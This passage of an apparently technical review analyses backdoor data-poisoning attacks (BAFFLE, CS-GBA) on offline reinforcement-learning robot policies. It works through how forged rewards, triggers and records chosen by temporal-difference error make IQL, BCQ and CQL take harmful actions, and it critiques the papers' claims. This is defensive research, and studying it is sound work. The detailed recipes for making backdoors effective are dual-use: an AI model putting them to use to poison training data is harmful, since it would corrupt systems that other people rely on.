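The table applies the invented numbers to all four methods. Each percentage is how far the policy moves, on average, from the good action (0%) to the bad one (100%). For BCQ, this is the chance of picking the bad action. The TD3+BC figures assume that the estimated value changes linearly between the two torques. BCQ chooses among ten candidate actions without adjusting them, and IQL uses β = 3 on unscaled rewards. In the middle columns, the record keeps the original next state but raises the reward, so the bad action looks 1 point better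 than the good one. In the last columns, the record contains the true next state and reward, so the bad action looks 99 points worse.

| Learner | 1 better, 30% share | 1 better, 70% share | 1 better, 100% share | 99 worse, 30% share | 99 worse, 70% share | 99 worse, 100% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 30% | 70% | 100% | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| TD3+BC | 30% | 70% | 100% | 9% | 49% | 79% |
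| BCQ | 97% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| IQL | 90% | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

BAFFLE and CS-GBA write records of the kind in the middle columns. For these records, cloning and TD3+BC track the share of poison among similar records, while BCQ and IQL switch almost completely to the bad action when its estimated value is slightly higher. This could help the attacker by letting BCQ and IQL learn the backdoor even where most similar records are clean, but it could also hurt the attack by making them take the bad action in ordinary states that resemble the trigger.

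Accurate recorded outcomes would protect BCQ and IQL only if the dataset still contained some good actions near the trigger. If it contains none, both copy the bad action completely. TD3+BC is the only one of the four that moves away from the bad action, because its actor can follow the critic's gradient toward an action that appears in no similar record. This helps only if the critic has correctly estimated the good action's value from clean states.

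These contrasts would be less sharp in real networks. In the model, IQL flips from 0% to 100% as the last good records disappear. A real V network also learns from neighboring states, so it would change more gradually. Wang and colleagues' work on UBA-ORL gives some support to the broad dependence on the surrounding records. They found that the response to a trigger depends on which actions accompany it in the data the learner retains.

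### What BAFFLE did to these learners

The table shows each poisoned policy's return in Gong and colleagues' experiments, first without the trigger and then with the trigger on for 20 consecutive steps. The last row shows the average normalized drop.

| Task | Behavior cloning | TD3+BC | BCQ | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3544 / 699 | 3564 / 732 | 3331 / 1552 | 3570 / 858 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4174 / 2296 | 4555 / 1924 | 4635 / 2025 | 4451 / 1586 |
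| Walker2D | 835 / 303 | 2946 / 796 | 2883 / 1185 | 1629 / 724 |
| Carla-Lane | 400 / 207 | 49 / −18 | 221 / 23 | 420 / 379 |
| Average drop | 59.9% | 61.9% | 56.5% | 53.0% |

All four methods learned the backdoor, and their averages are within nine points of one another. A high local poison share would explain this similarity, since all four would then reproduce the bad action. But the experiment recorded returns, not actions, so different behavior could also have produced similar losses.

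TD3+BC and plain cloning are almost indistinguishable in Hopper, where half the data come from an expert. This fits the calculation in which the forged values leave the cloning term dominant. In Carla-Lane, TD3+BC's clean return of 49 shows that it had hardly learned to drive, so the task is not a real test of it.

IQL's result in Carla-Lane does not fit the model. A learner that clones the only action paired with the trigger in its data should lose about as much as behavior cloning, which fell from 400 to 207. IQL fell only from 420 to 379, a normalized drop of 9.1%. Activation clustering separated triggered from clean images in IQL's network with a score of 0.94 out of 1, so the network did detect the trigger.

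IQL's record weights might explain the difference. Poisoned records have weights near 1 if the bad action is the only one recorded in triggered frames. In ordinary frames where the recorded actions differ a lot in estimated value, the better ones can have weights of up to 100. The poison would then have less influence on the shared network than its 10% share of the records suggests. Gong and colleagues did not report the weights, but training another IQL agent with β = 0 would be an easy way to test this explanation. If the weights protected IQL, its loss should rise to about that of behavior cloning.

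### BAFFLE and CS-GBA against IQL and BCQ

Zhao and colleagues ran BAFFLE with 10% poison and CS-GBA with 5% on both IQL and BCQ. The table shows each policy's clean return, its return with the trigger on for one step in every ten, and the share of clean return lost.

| Task and learner | BAFFLE, clean / triggered | Loss | CS-GBA, clean / triggered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, IQL | 1227 / 511 | 58% | 1429 / 141 | 90% |
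| Walker2D, BCQ | 2052 / 1081 | 47% | 2035 / 372 | 82% |
| Half-Cheetah, IQL | 4641 / 3367 | 27% | 4672 / 2395 | 49% |
| Half-Cheetah, BCQ | 4591 / 3569 | 22% | 4607 / 3288 | 29% |
| Hopper, IQL | 1006 / 37 | 96% | 1057 / 35 | 97% |
| Hopper, BCQ | 2157 / 2043 | 5% | 2174 / 1139 | 48% |

CS-GBA produces the lower triggered return in all six rows with half as much poison. Clean returns are about the same under both attacks or somewhat higher under CS-GBA. Across all six trigger schedules, CS-GBA gives the lower return in 31 of 36 comparisons.

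The two attacks are effectively tied against IQL in Hopper. Returns of 35 and 37 are so low that the robot must have fallen almost at once, so neither attack could do better. The Half-Cheetah result for BCQ is also close. These are single values, and chance can change them noticeably. For example, in Walker2D, the BCQ policy poisoned with BAFFLE earned 2287 with five triggered steps in a row, 11% more than it earned with no trigger.

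BAFFLE's original results provide a check on the baseline, which Zhao and colleagues reran themselves. On the Half-Cheetah medium dataset, with the same trigger schedule, Gong and colleagues report that BCQ's score fell by 43%, from 4635 to 2629. That loss is about twice what Zhao and colleagues found in their BAFFLE runs, and larger than the loss under CS-GBA. IQL lost 37%, less than under CS-GBA. In Walker2D, BCQ and IQL each lost 57%, compared with 82% and 90% under CS-GBA. By these figures, CS-GBA did more damage than BAFFLE in every case except BCQ on Half-Cheetah. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different versions of the datasets or different code.

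The evidence that BCQ resists BAFFLE in Hopper is even weaker. Zhao and colleagues attribute the resistance to BCQ's generative constraints, which they say BAFFLE fails to break when triggers are sparse. But in the original experiments, BCQ's score in Hopper fell from 3331 to 1486 on the same trigger schedule. Those experiments used the medium-expert dataset, while Zhao and colleagues used the medium one. The choice of dataset is a more likely explanation for the different results, because a generative model that reproduces recorded actions cannot reject a forged one.

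The way BCQ chooses among candidate actions may explain why the dataset matters so much. If many clean records in the medium data resemble BAFFLE's median trigger, the candidates include good actions as well as bad ones. A small change in the critic's ranking could then make a working backdoor harmless. Printing the candidates and their scores for a few triggered states would show whether this happened.

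Zhao and colleagues tested CS-GBA's components separately only against CQL, so the published results do not show which of them hurts IQL and BCQ. The rarer trigger is a plausible cause, since it would leave fewer good actions among the records that resemble a triggered state. Staying near the recorded action seems less important against IQL and BCQ than against CQL, because neither lowers the value of a recorded action for being unusual. However, BCQ's generative model may reproduce scattered, unusual actions less faithfully than common ones.

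Zhao and colleagues did not attack TD3+BC, but a rarer trigger should work against it too, because its torque moves closer to the bad action as good actions disappear from similar states. The extra reward should add very little.

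## Value pessimism: how CQL treats the triggered action

TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL all tie the policy to recorded actions. CQL instead changes the critic's values, raising those of recorded actions and lowering those of others, and leaves the policy free to choose the action with the highest value. An attack on CQL therefore works only if the critic gives the bad action a higher value than the good one when the trigger appears. Zhao and colleagues argue that CQL's penalty lowers the bad action's value unless the attacker takes care to prevent this. But the penalty raises the values of recorded actions, which include the bad action because the attacker put it in the dataset.

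### The loss and its gradient

Kumar and colleagues train the critic to minimize

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the mix of actions recorded in state s, and V(s') is the average value of the current policy's actions in the next state. The squared term, the Bellman error, keeps each recorded action's value close to its training target. The first bracketed term is CQL's penalty, scaled by α.

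The logarithm in the penalty, known as log-sum-exp, is a soft maximum. For two actions with values 4 and 3 it equals 4.31, and for two actions with values 300 and 290 it is almost exactly 300. Minimizing it lowers the highest action values in each state. The next term is subtracted, so minimizing the loss raises the values of recorded actions.

The gradient shows how the two terms combine. For one action in one state, the penalty contributes

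$$\alpha\left(\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}} - \hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\right)$$

The fraction is the action's softmax share, its probability under a policy that chooses actions in proportion to $e^{Q}$. Training moves against the gradient, so the penalty lowers an action's value when its softmax share exceeds its share of the records, and raises the value when the softmax share is smaller.

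Suppose a state has two possible actions and the dataset records only one of them. The critic values the recorded action at 3 and the alternative at 4, so the recorded action has a softmax share of 27% and a data share of 100%. With α = 5, the penalty pushes the recorded action's value up with a gradient of magnitude 3.66 and pushes the alternative's value down equally hard. The gradient shrinks as the softmax share approaches the data share.

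A program cannot sum over every possible torque, so Kumar and colleagues estimate the log-sum-exp from 10 random actions and 10 actions drawn from the current policy. In a task with six torques, a random action comes within 0.2 of a given action on every torque about once in 15,600 tries. The downward push on any particular action's value therefore comes mostly from the policy's own samples, so CQL lowers the value of a bad action mainly once the policy has started to choose it.

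### The argument that CQL suppresses the bad action

Zhao and colleagues call CQL "the strongest defense against data poisoning". They write that an attacker who inserts a random action, or the worst action overall, will often fail even with a high reward. According to them, CQL treats such an action as out of distribution and lowers its value, so CS-GBA keeps its bad actions close to recorded ones.

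*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related argument about attacks that change only rewards. Efficient offline learners mostly consider policies that the data support, so poisoning those policies should influence training more than poisoning others. In the paper's experiments, its own attack usually worked, but inverting randomly chosen rewards had almost no effect except on one Hopper dataset.

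That result is consistent with the idea that support matters, but a reward attack does not change the recorded actions, so it is limited to the support the dataset already has. BAFFLE and CS-GBA create support by writing new actions into the dataset.

Zhao and colleagues also explain how CQL suppresses bad actions by citing only the penalty's log-sum-exp term, leaving out the term that raises the values of recorded actions.

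### The bad action is the recorded one

In a triggered state, the poisoned records show the bad action. If no clean record resembles that state, the bad action's data share is 100% and the good action's is zero. Because an action's softmax share can't exceed 100% or fall below zero, the penalty can only raise the bad action's value and lower the good action's.

This follows from the proofs of Kumar and colleagues. They note that CQL raises the value of any action that is more common in the data than under the policy, so it may overestimate common recorded actions. CQL guarantees only that the average value over the policy's actions is not too high. They accept this because it makes the method less pessimistic overall. On clean data the overestimation does little harm, since common actions in a competent robot's records are usually decent.

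They also prove that, for a closely related version of the penalty, CQL maximizes return in the environment that the dataset describes, minus a charge at every state the policy visits:

$$\alpha\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

With two possible actions and a local poison share of w, CQL penalizes a policy that always takes the bad action by α(1 − w)/w and one that always takes the good action by αw/(1 − w). The table shows both penalties for α = 5.

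| Local poison share | Charge for always taking the bad action | Charge for always taking the good action |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 45 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 495 |

Zhao and colleagues' account matches the top row, where clean records dominate and CQL penalizes the bad action heavily. In the bottom rows, the same formula helps the attack. CQL only compares an action with those recorded in similar states, and has no separate test for whether the action is harmful or unusual.

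The ratio in this penalty also appears in work on data coverage. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) measure coverage by the largest ratio of how often a policy takes an action in a state to how often that action appears there in the data. Their attack uses no trigger and alters the data to erase rare sequences of behavior. They report that changing 1% of the data by 5% can cut performance by 90%. A backdoor also reduces coverage, but only near the trigger, where good actions become rare. If 99% of the data there is poisoned, a policy that always takes the good action has a ratio of 100.

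CQL's guarantee against overestimation does not help either, because it assumes that recorded rewards and next states differ from the true ones only by chance. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, quadrupling the number of records halves this error. They treat a dataset that happens to contain only a favorable next state as a case of sampling error, but the attacker's records contain a favorable next state every time. In the earlier example, the forged target for the bad action was 301 and the true value was 201, and this gap of 100 would remain however many such records the dataset held.

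Li and colleagues found that pessimistic learners have an incentive to stay within the data. That incentive does not steer CQL away from the bad action either, because the poisoned transition keeps its original next state, which is an ordinary moment in the gait.

### A model with two actions

A small illustrative model, not taken from any of the papers, shows how much influence similar clean records must have to block the attack.

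Let the triggered state have one bad and one good action, with values $Q_b$ and $Q_g$. The poisoned records give the bad action a target y. The good action has a value q carried over from similar clean states. The local poison share is w, so the records show the bad action with frequency w and the good one with frequency 1 − w. If both squared errors have equal weight, the critic minimizes

$$\alpha\left[\log\left(e^{Q_b}+e^{Q_g}\right) - wQ_b - (1-w)Q_g\right] + \tfrac12(Q_b-y)^2 + \tfrac12(Q_g-q)^2$$

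Write p for the softmax share of the bad action. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$Q_b = y + \alpha(w-p), \qquad Q_g = q - \alpha(w-p)$$

The penalty moves the two values by the same amount in opposite directions. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$Q_b - Q_g = y - q + 2\alpha(w-p)$$

The two actions tie when p = ½. A larger w raises the bad action's value relative to the good one's, so the bad action wins when

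$$w > \frac12 + \frac{q-y}{2\alpha}$$

With q = 4, y = 3 and α = 5, the good action starts one point ahead and the threshold for w is 0.6. If every similar record shows the bad action (w = 1), the values settle at about 4.12 for the bad action and 2.88 for the good one, so the policy chooses the bad action. The pessimism penalty creates the backdoor in this example, because without it the values would stay at 3 for the bad action and 4 for the good one, and the policy would choose the good action.

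If the forged target is instead one point above the good action's value, the threshold falls to 0.4. Without the penalty, the bad action would win at every w. With α = 5, it loses whenever fewer than 40% of similar records show it, so pessimism protects the policy in that range.

| α | Threshold if the good action starts 1 point ahead | Threshold if the bad action starts 1 point ahead |
|---|---|---|
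| 0.5 | bad action never wins | bad action always wins |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

As α grows, both thresholds approach one half. A very pessimistic critic's ranking of the actions depends little on the recorded rewards and outcomes, and the action that is more common in the records ranks higher. Raising α therefore helps the attacker if most similar records are poisoned and the good action ranked higher before the increase, but hurts the attacker if most are clean and the bad action ranked higher.

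BAFFLE and CS-GBA write records that should usually put the bad action slightly ahead, as in the earlier example with targets of 301 and 300. If the critic also values the good action correctly, the right-hand column applies and pessimism never turns a failed backdoor into a working one. It can still make a working backdoor harder for critic errors to reverse. With w = 1 and α = 5, it increases the bad action's lead from 1 point to about 2.1. But a lead of one point in 300 is small, and critic errors will put the good action ahead in some states. In those states, the penalty can put the bad action ahead again if the local poison share is high.

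Even at w = 1, the penalty can't make the bad action win if it starts more than α points behind. In the earlier example, a truthful record of the fall put it 99 points behind, far too much for α = 5. The kept next state therefore matters about as much against CQL in this model as it did in the earlier arithmetic.

The model simplifies CQL in several ways:

- A real critic rates a continuous range of torques, and the model has two separate actions. Raising one action's value in a real network also raises the values of similar actions.
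- CQL weights each squared error by how often the action appears in the data. With that weighting, the first threshold for α = 5 is about 0.55 instead of 0.60.
- The targets stay fixed here. In training they depend on the value of the next state, which changes as the critic learns.
- Clean records either count as similar or do not, while a network gives some of them partial influence.

The equal weights matter most, because they decide how firmly clean states hold up the good action's value. If that error has weight k instead of 1, the threshold becomes

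$$\frac12 + \frac{q-y}{\alpha(1+1/k)}$$

With k = 0.1, the threshold in the first example falls from 0.60 to about 0.52, and at w = 1 the penalty can make up a deficit of 27.5 points instead of 5. Clean neighbors make the attack harder by raising the share of good actions and by supporting the good action's value when the penalty pushes it down. Both effects are weaker when the network can easily distinguish triggered states from ordinary ones.

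The first simplification leaves out another possible defense of CS-GBA's action search. Suppose the clean records near a triggered state show a torque of 0.6. When CQL raises the value at 0.6, a smooth critic also raises it at 0.5, but hardly at all at −0.8. A bad action of 0.5 therefore gains some value from the clean records, which could help the attack if the local poison share is low. The good action gains at least as much, so the forged outcome still has to raise the bad action's value above the good action's. Changing one torque by 0.1 also may not do much damage.

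### What BAFFLE and CS-GBA did to CQL

Zhao and colleagues trained CQL on data poisoned by BAFFLE at 10% and by CS-GBA at 5%. Each cell gives the return under BAFFLE, then under CS-GBA.

| Task | No trigger | One step in every 10 | One step in every 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3402 / 3430 | 1336 / 452 | 3234 / 3166 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4695 / 4726 | 2944 / 2873 | 3814 / 3669 |
| Hopper | 951 / 1941 | 29 / 33 | 286 / 1377 |

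CS-GBA has a large advantage only in Walker2D with a trigger every 10 steps, where it removes 87% of clean return and BAFFLE removes 61%. On the same schedule in Half-Cheetah, CS-GBA removes 39% and BAFFLE 37%. In Hopper, both attacks make the robot fail almost at once, and they differ mainly in clean return, which is about twice as high under CS-GBA. Zhao and colleagues describe BAFFLE's Hopper result as a collapse of the policy rather than a working backdoor.

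CS-GBA's advantage over BAFFLE in Walker2D nearly disappears when the trigger appears every 20 steps, with returns of 3234 and 3166. The trained networks are the same on both schedules, so what CQL learned to do in a triggered state doesn't change, but the robot has twice as long to recover. The return of 452 is therefore poor evidence that CS-GBA's actions got past a penalty that had blocked BAFFLE's. CQL may have learned both kinds of bad action equally well, with CS-GBA's being a little harder to recover from within ten steps.

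The attacks also use different triggers, and this alone could explain much of the advantage over BAFFLE. In every comparison against CQL, the rare combination removed a larger share of clean return than BAFFLE's medians did. The evidence that searching for nearby actions helps is weaker. When an ablation replaced the search with a reversed objective, CQL's Walker2D return still fell to 994 with a trigger every 10 steps, so CQL's penalty did not prevent the attack from working there.

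BAFFLE offers another test because it does not constrain its bad actions to stay near recorded ones. If CQL suppressed such actions, it should lose less return than learners without its penalty. Gong et al. and Zhao et al. each ran BAFFLE at a 10% poisoning rate against CQL, BCQ and IQL. The table shows the share of clean return that each policy lost when the trigger appeared every 10 steps.

| Task | Experiments by | CQL | BCQ | IQL |
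|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | Gong and colleagues | 35% | 57% | 57% |
| Walker2D | Zhao and colleagues | 61% | 47% | 58% |
| Half-Cheetah | Gong and colleagues | 35% | 43% | 37% |
| Half-Cheetah | Zhao and colleagues | 37% | 22% | 27% |
| Hopper | Gong and colleagues | 28% | 55% | 39% |
| Hopper | Zhao and colleagues | 97% | 5% | 96% |

CQL lost the least of the three learners in every task in the original experiments, but the most in every task in the rerun. The original results fit Zhao and colleagues' view that pessimism resists BAFFLE, but the rerun contradicts it.

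The two teams' different datasets may explain the Hopper results, but they less easily explain those in Walker2D and Half-Cheetah, where both teams used medium data. In Walker2D, CQL's triggered return was 2297 in the original and 1336 in the rerun, a difference of 961. The difference between BAFFLE and CS-GBA within the rerun was smaller, at 884. Different values of α could be one cause. Gong and colleagues used the default settings of a public code library, and Zhao and colleagues do not report theirs.

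Gong and colleagues report that CQL lost an average of 49.5% by the normalized measure across their four tasks when the trigger stayed on for 20 consecutive steps, less than IQL, BCQ or TD3+BC. The Hopper part of the CQL average looks unreliable, because its percentages imply a clean return of about 3,530 but the same table lists 3,075. Using 3,075 throughout would lower the average to about 47%, and CQL's loss would still be the smallest of the four algorithms.

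CQL's smaller average loss could come from a better clean policy rather than from its penalty. In Walker2D, its clean return was higher than BCQ's and more than twice IQL's, and a policy that walks better may also recover better from the same bad torque.

### Varying α

Training CQL at several values of α, with the poisoned dataset and trigger held fixed, would test the two views. Each run should be repeated with different random seeds. A larger α should make the policy take the bad action less often in triggered states if the penalty suppresses that action, and more often if the penalty treats it as recorded behavior. The two-action model predicts both results in different parts of the gait, depending on whether the local poison share is above or below one half, so the experiment should group triggered states by that share before averaging.

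Neither BAFFLE nor CS-GBA includes such a sweep. Zhao and colleagues vary the attack but keep the victim's penalty fixed. Gong and colleagues vary the learning algorithm, which changes much more than α.

One of Gong and colleagues' nine algorithms, offline soft actor-critic (SAC), is roughly CQL without the penalty (α = 0), because Kumar and colleagues built their version of CQL for robot tasks by adding the penalty to SAC. Offline SAC had the smallest average loss of the nine, 44.0%. But its clean returns were only 496 in Hopper, −300 in Half-Cheetah, 756 in Walker2D and −16 in Carla-Lane. A policy that performs this poorly without the trigger has little return to lose, so these results provide almost no evidence about the penalty's effect. A useful sweep of α would have to stay within the range that still produces a competent policy.

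The sweep should also use fixed values of α. Kumar and colleagues usually tuned α automatically when training on the robot tasks. They set a threshold of 10 for the gap between the log-sum-exp and the value of recorded actions, and α rises when the average gap exceeds the threshold and falls toward zero otherwise. Automatic tuning worked better on those tasks than a constant α of 5. But the average covers the whole dataset, at least 90% of which is clean in these attacks, so ordinary states largely determine how strong the penalty is in triggered ones. α could also differ between two attacks, and comparing them would then mix the effect of the attack with that of the penalty.

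Returns alone would not show whether the penalty helps the attack, because the Walker2D results show that returns depend heavily on recovery time. A more direct test would use the critic's values. For a sample of triggered states, one could compare the estimated value of the bad action with that of the original action, which the attacker overwrote but the clean dataset still contains. If the gap moved steadily in the bad action's favor as α increased, the penalty would be helping the attack in those states.

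## How much poison is needed and what it costs in clean return

BAFFLE poisons 10% of the dataset and CS-GBA poisons 5%, but neither figure is a measured minimum. An attacker wants to poison as few records as possible, because each one could reveal the attack or damage the ordinary behavior that a developer tests before deployment.

### BAFFLE's sweep from 10% to 40%

Gong and colleagues trained their nine learners on all four tasks with poison fractions of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, then measured return without the trigger. Clean return tended to fall as the fraction rose. They also built a second version of each dataset by adding the poison to the full set of clean records. The table shows the average loss of clean return at 10% poison, compared with agents trained on clean data.

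| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Carla-Lane | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison replaces clean records | 9.6% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| Poison added to clean records | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 0.6% | 3.8% |

Over all tasks and fractions, the two methods differed by only 0.9% on average. Losing clean records at random therefore seems to do little harm, probably because a million records from one robot contain many near-duplicates. In Walker2D, the agents did worse when no clean records were lost. Keeping those records should not hurt performance, so differences of two or three points may reflect chance in training. Gong and colleagues chose replacement for the rest of their experiments because a developer could notice that a dataset had grown.

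The largest single loss was about 35%, for BEAR in Hopper. BEAR is an actor-critic method designed to limit errors in value estimates, and Gong and colleagues note that its results in Hopper vary widely even without poison. They report changes below 6.1% in the other 35 combinations of learner and task. BEAR alone does not explain why losses are larger in Hopper than in the other tasks, because without it the average loss in Hopper would still be about 6%, twice the loss in Walker2D.

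The small average change in return on Carla-Lane is weaker evidence than it looks that poisoning preserves clean performance. Five of the nine poisoned agents earned less than 50, while the best clean agent earned 440. Since poisoning changed their returns so little, these five must have driven almost as badly without it, which left little room for their returns to fall.

Gong and colleagues conclude that 10% is a good setting because it preserves clean return in most cases. They expected more poison to make agents more sensitive to the trigger, but they report triggered returns only at 10%. The sweep therefore shows roughly how much poison an attacker can add before clean return drops too far. They tried no fraction below 10%, so the smallest amount that would work can't be determined from the sweep.

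### Selecting records by temporal-difference error

CS-GBA tries to get more damage out of each poisoned record by choosing the 5% of transitions with the largest temporal-difference errors. Zhao and colleagues compute these errors with their proxy critic:

$$\delta_{TD} = \left| r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{proxy}}(s', a') - Q_{\text{proxy}}(s, a) \right|$$

Suppose the critic values a recorded action at 300. If the reward is 3 and the discounted value of the next state is 297, the error is 0. If the next state is better than expected, with a discounted value of 337, the error is 40.

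Critics usually learn by reducing the squared error. With the target held fixed, the gradient of half the squared error is, up to sign, $\delta_{TD}$ times the gradient of Q. Other things being equal, a record with an error of 40 therefore produces a gradient forty times as large as a record with an error of 1. For this reason, prioritized experience replay, a method for online learners that reuse stored experience, trains more often on records with large errors. Zhao and colleagues argue that poison in such records will spread quickly through the Q-function.

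The difficulty is that the score belongs to the original record. The attack then replaces the action and the reward and changes part of the state, so the victim's critic faces a different error:

$$\left| \tilde r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(\tilde s, \tilde a) \right|$$

CS-GBA scores each record once, after the proxy has converged. A large error at that point means the proxy failed to fit the record, perhaps because similar records pushed its estimate in the other direction, so the record may have had little influence on what the critic finally learned. Prioritized replay instead keeps updating its scores, and a record loses priority as the critic learns to fit it. In addition, if a record's error was large because its action was unusual, the error may not be large for the victim once the attacker has overwritten that action.

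A poisoned record keeps its original next state, which can help or hurt the attack. In the example, the record with the unexpectedly good outcome gives the bad action a target of 341 after the attacker raises the reward to 4, which is 41 more than the good action's 300. If the robot had stumbled instead, and the discounted value of the next state was only 257, the original target would have been 260 and the absolute error also 40. After poisoning, the bad action's target would be 261, which is 39 less than the good action's. The formula uses the absolute value of the error, so it scores both records the same. Comparing records with positive and negative errors would show whether keeping the next state affects the result.

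Selection could also help the attack through the states it picks. The simulated physics always gives the same outcome for the same state and action, so large errors probably mark states that the critic fits poorly, such as hard foot impacts and near-falls. Few clean records may resemble these states, so poisoned records would make up a larger share of the data around them. A bad torque may also do more harm to a robot that is already off balance. But in the tests, the trigger appears at fixed intervals or from a random moment, so it will mostly appear during ordinary strides, and the policy would have to generalize the bad action to those. Zhao and colleagues do not report where in the gait their selected records lie.

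### Selected records against random ones

Zhao and colleagues tested the selection of records by attacking CQL at a 5% poisoning rate, poisoning either random records or those with the largest errors. Each cell gives the return for random records, then for selected ones.

| Trigger schedule | Walker2D | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean return) | 3485 / 3430 | 4796 / 4726 | 1989 / 1941 |
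| One step in every 10 | 2972 / 452 | 3310 / 2873 | 1031 / 33 |
| One step in every 20 | 3290 / 3166 | 4019 / 3669 | 1711 / 1377 |
| One step in every 50 | 3358 / 3176 | 4436 / 4266 | 1967 / 1930 |
| 5 steps in a row | 2719 / 1973 | 4728 / 4642 | 1660 / 1314 |
| 10 steps in a row | 2057 / 1769 | 4708 / 4534 | 1503 / 1236 |
| 20 steps in a row | 1803 / 1791 | 4691 / 4371 | 1486 / 1256 |

Selected records gave the lower triggered return in all eighteen comparisons, and with them the trigger removed a larger share of the policy's own clean return in sixteen. No other component lowered triggered return as consistently, and selection reduced clean return by only 1.5% to 2.4%. Choosing records this way appears to strengthen the attack on CQL.

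The size of the benefit is much less certain. With the trigger at one step in every 10, selection raised the loss from 15% to 87% in Walker2D and from 48% to 98% in Hopper, but only from 31% to 39% in Half-Cheetah. When the trigger appeared half as often in Walker2D, the loss was 6% without selection and 8% with it. When the trigger stayed on for 20 steps, the loss was 48% with or without selection.

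That last result is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' statement that random selection consistently fails to degrade the policy. The policy trained on randomly selected records lost nearly half its return in response to the trigger. It may have learned the backdoor, or 20 false readings in a row may disturb any policy. The missing test on clean agents would have shown whether such readings also disturb a policy that was never poisoned.

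The selected column also contains the same figures as CS-GBA's columns in all of Zhao and colleagues' other CQL comparisons. If that one Walker2D policy was unusually fragile, every ablation would exaggerate the benefit of the component it tested. Replacing any component at least doubles the return of 452, perhaps because the components work well only together or because 452 is an outlier.

The comparison with BAFFLE gives indirect evidence that the amount of poison matters when the attacker selects records at random. In Zhao and colleagues' rerun, with one triggered step in every 10, BAFFLE removed 61% of CQL's clean return in Walker2D after poisoning 10% of the data. CS-GBA's trigger and actions, placed in a random 5% of records, removed 15%. In Half-Cheetah, the figures were 37% for BAFFLE and 31% for CS-GBA. CS-GBA's new trigger and actions therefore did not make up for halving the amount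 of poison, but the two attacks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of that amount.

### Raising the dose from 5% to 10%

Zhao and colleagues also doubled CS-GBA's poison fraction from 5% to 10%. In a separate test, they kept the fraction at 5% but poisoned the records ranked between the top 5% and the top 10% by error, instead of the top 5%. The table shows CQL's clean return after these attacks, with random selection and BAFFLE for comparison.

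| Poisoned records | Walker2D | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, random | 3485 | 4796 | 1989 |
| 5%, largest errors | 3430 | 4726 | 1941 |
| 5%, next band | 3087 | 4712 | 1820 |
| 10%, largest errors | 2382 | 4696 | 937 |
| 10%, BAFFLE | 3402 | 4695 | 951 |

Doubling the poisoned fraction cut clean return by 31% in Walker2D (from 3430 to 2382), by 52% in Hopper (from 1941 to 937), and by less than 1% in Half-Cheetah. A developer who knew what CQL normally earns on these datasets would probably notice the losses in Walker2D and Hopper.

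Adding more poison helps the attacker surprisingly little, and it does not always increase the damage, at least in single training runs. With the trigger at one step in every 10, more poison was followed by a fall in return from 452 to 213 in Walker2D, but return stayed at about 33 in Hopper and rose from 2873 to 3106 in Half-Cheetah. The damage increased most clearly in Walker2D with the trigger at one step in every 20, where return fell from 3166 to 1100, and in Half-Cheetah with 20 triggered steps in a row, where it fell from 4371 to 3368.

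When the trigger appeared every 10 steps, moving the poison from the largest errors to the next band weakened the attack, raising return from 452 to 1580 in Walker2D and from 2873 to 3345 in Half-Cheetah. But the next band did more damage in some other tests. In Hopper, with the trigger every 20 steps, return was 810 with the next band and 1377 with the largest errors. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the leverage of poison decays rapidly outside the top 5%, which is too strong a claim for these results. They also call 5% the optimal budget, but it was the smallest dose they tried, and the other team also settled on its smallest dose.

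The attack may lower clean return by removing informative records. If large errors occur at near-falls and recoveries, overwriting 100,000 of these transitions could leave the policy with few examples of how to regain its balance. Gong and colleagues compared replacing records with adding them, but they replaced random records, so their test does not rule this out.

An untriggered attack by Zhou and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible, because it suggests that a small set of unusual records can have a disproportionate effect. The attack did severe damage by altering 1% of the data to erase rare sequences. Zhou and colleagues theorize that missing sequences amplify learning errors exponentially.

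In all three tasks, poisoning the top 5% of records reduced clean return less than poisoning the next band. This is evidence against the removal explanation, which predicts the opposite if large errors mark the most informative records. The explanation could still hold if the two bands contain similar information, so that CQL can learn to recover from either one and fails only when it loses both. That would fit the Hopper results, where poisoning the top band reduced clean return by 48 points more than random selection did, poisoning the next band by 169 more, and poisoning both by 1052 more.

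Another possible explanation is that the policy mistakes ordinary states for triggered ones. In the earlier example of a single high reading, 5% poison gave a local poison share of 34%, and 10% would raise it to 53%. In the two-action model, a strongly pessimistic critic switches to the bad action when this share passes a point near one half, so a policy could suddenly start acting badly in ordinary states that have a high reading. But the same switch should also have lowered clean return in Half-Cheetah, where the bad actions clearly reduce return when the trigger is present, and clean return there barely changed.

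The poisoning rate alone cannot explain the Walker2D loss, since BAFFLE also poisoned 10% and left CQL with a clean return of 3402. The Hopper results are more ambiguous, because CQL's return was about 950 after either attack at 10% but was similar after the median-trigger attack at 5%.

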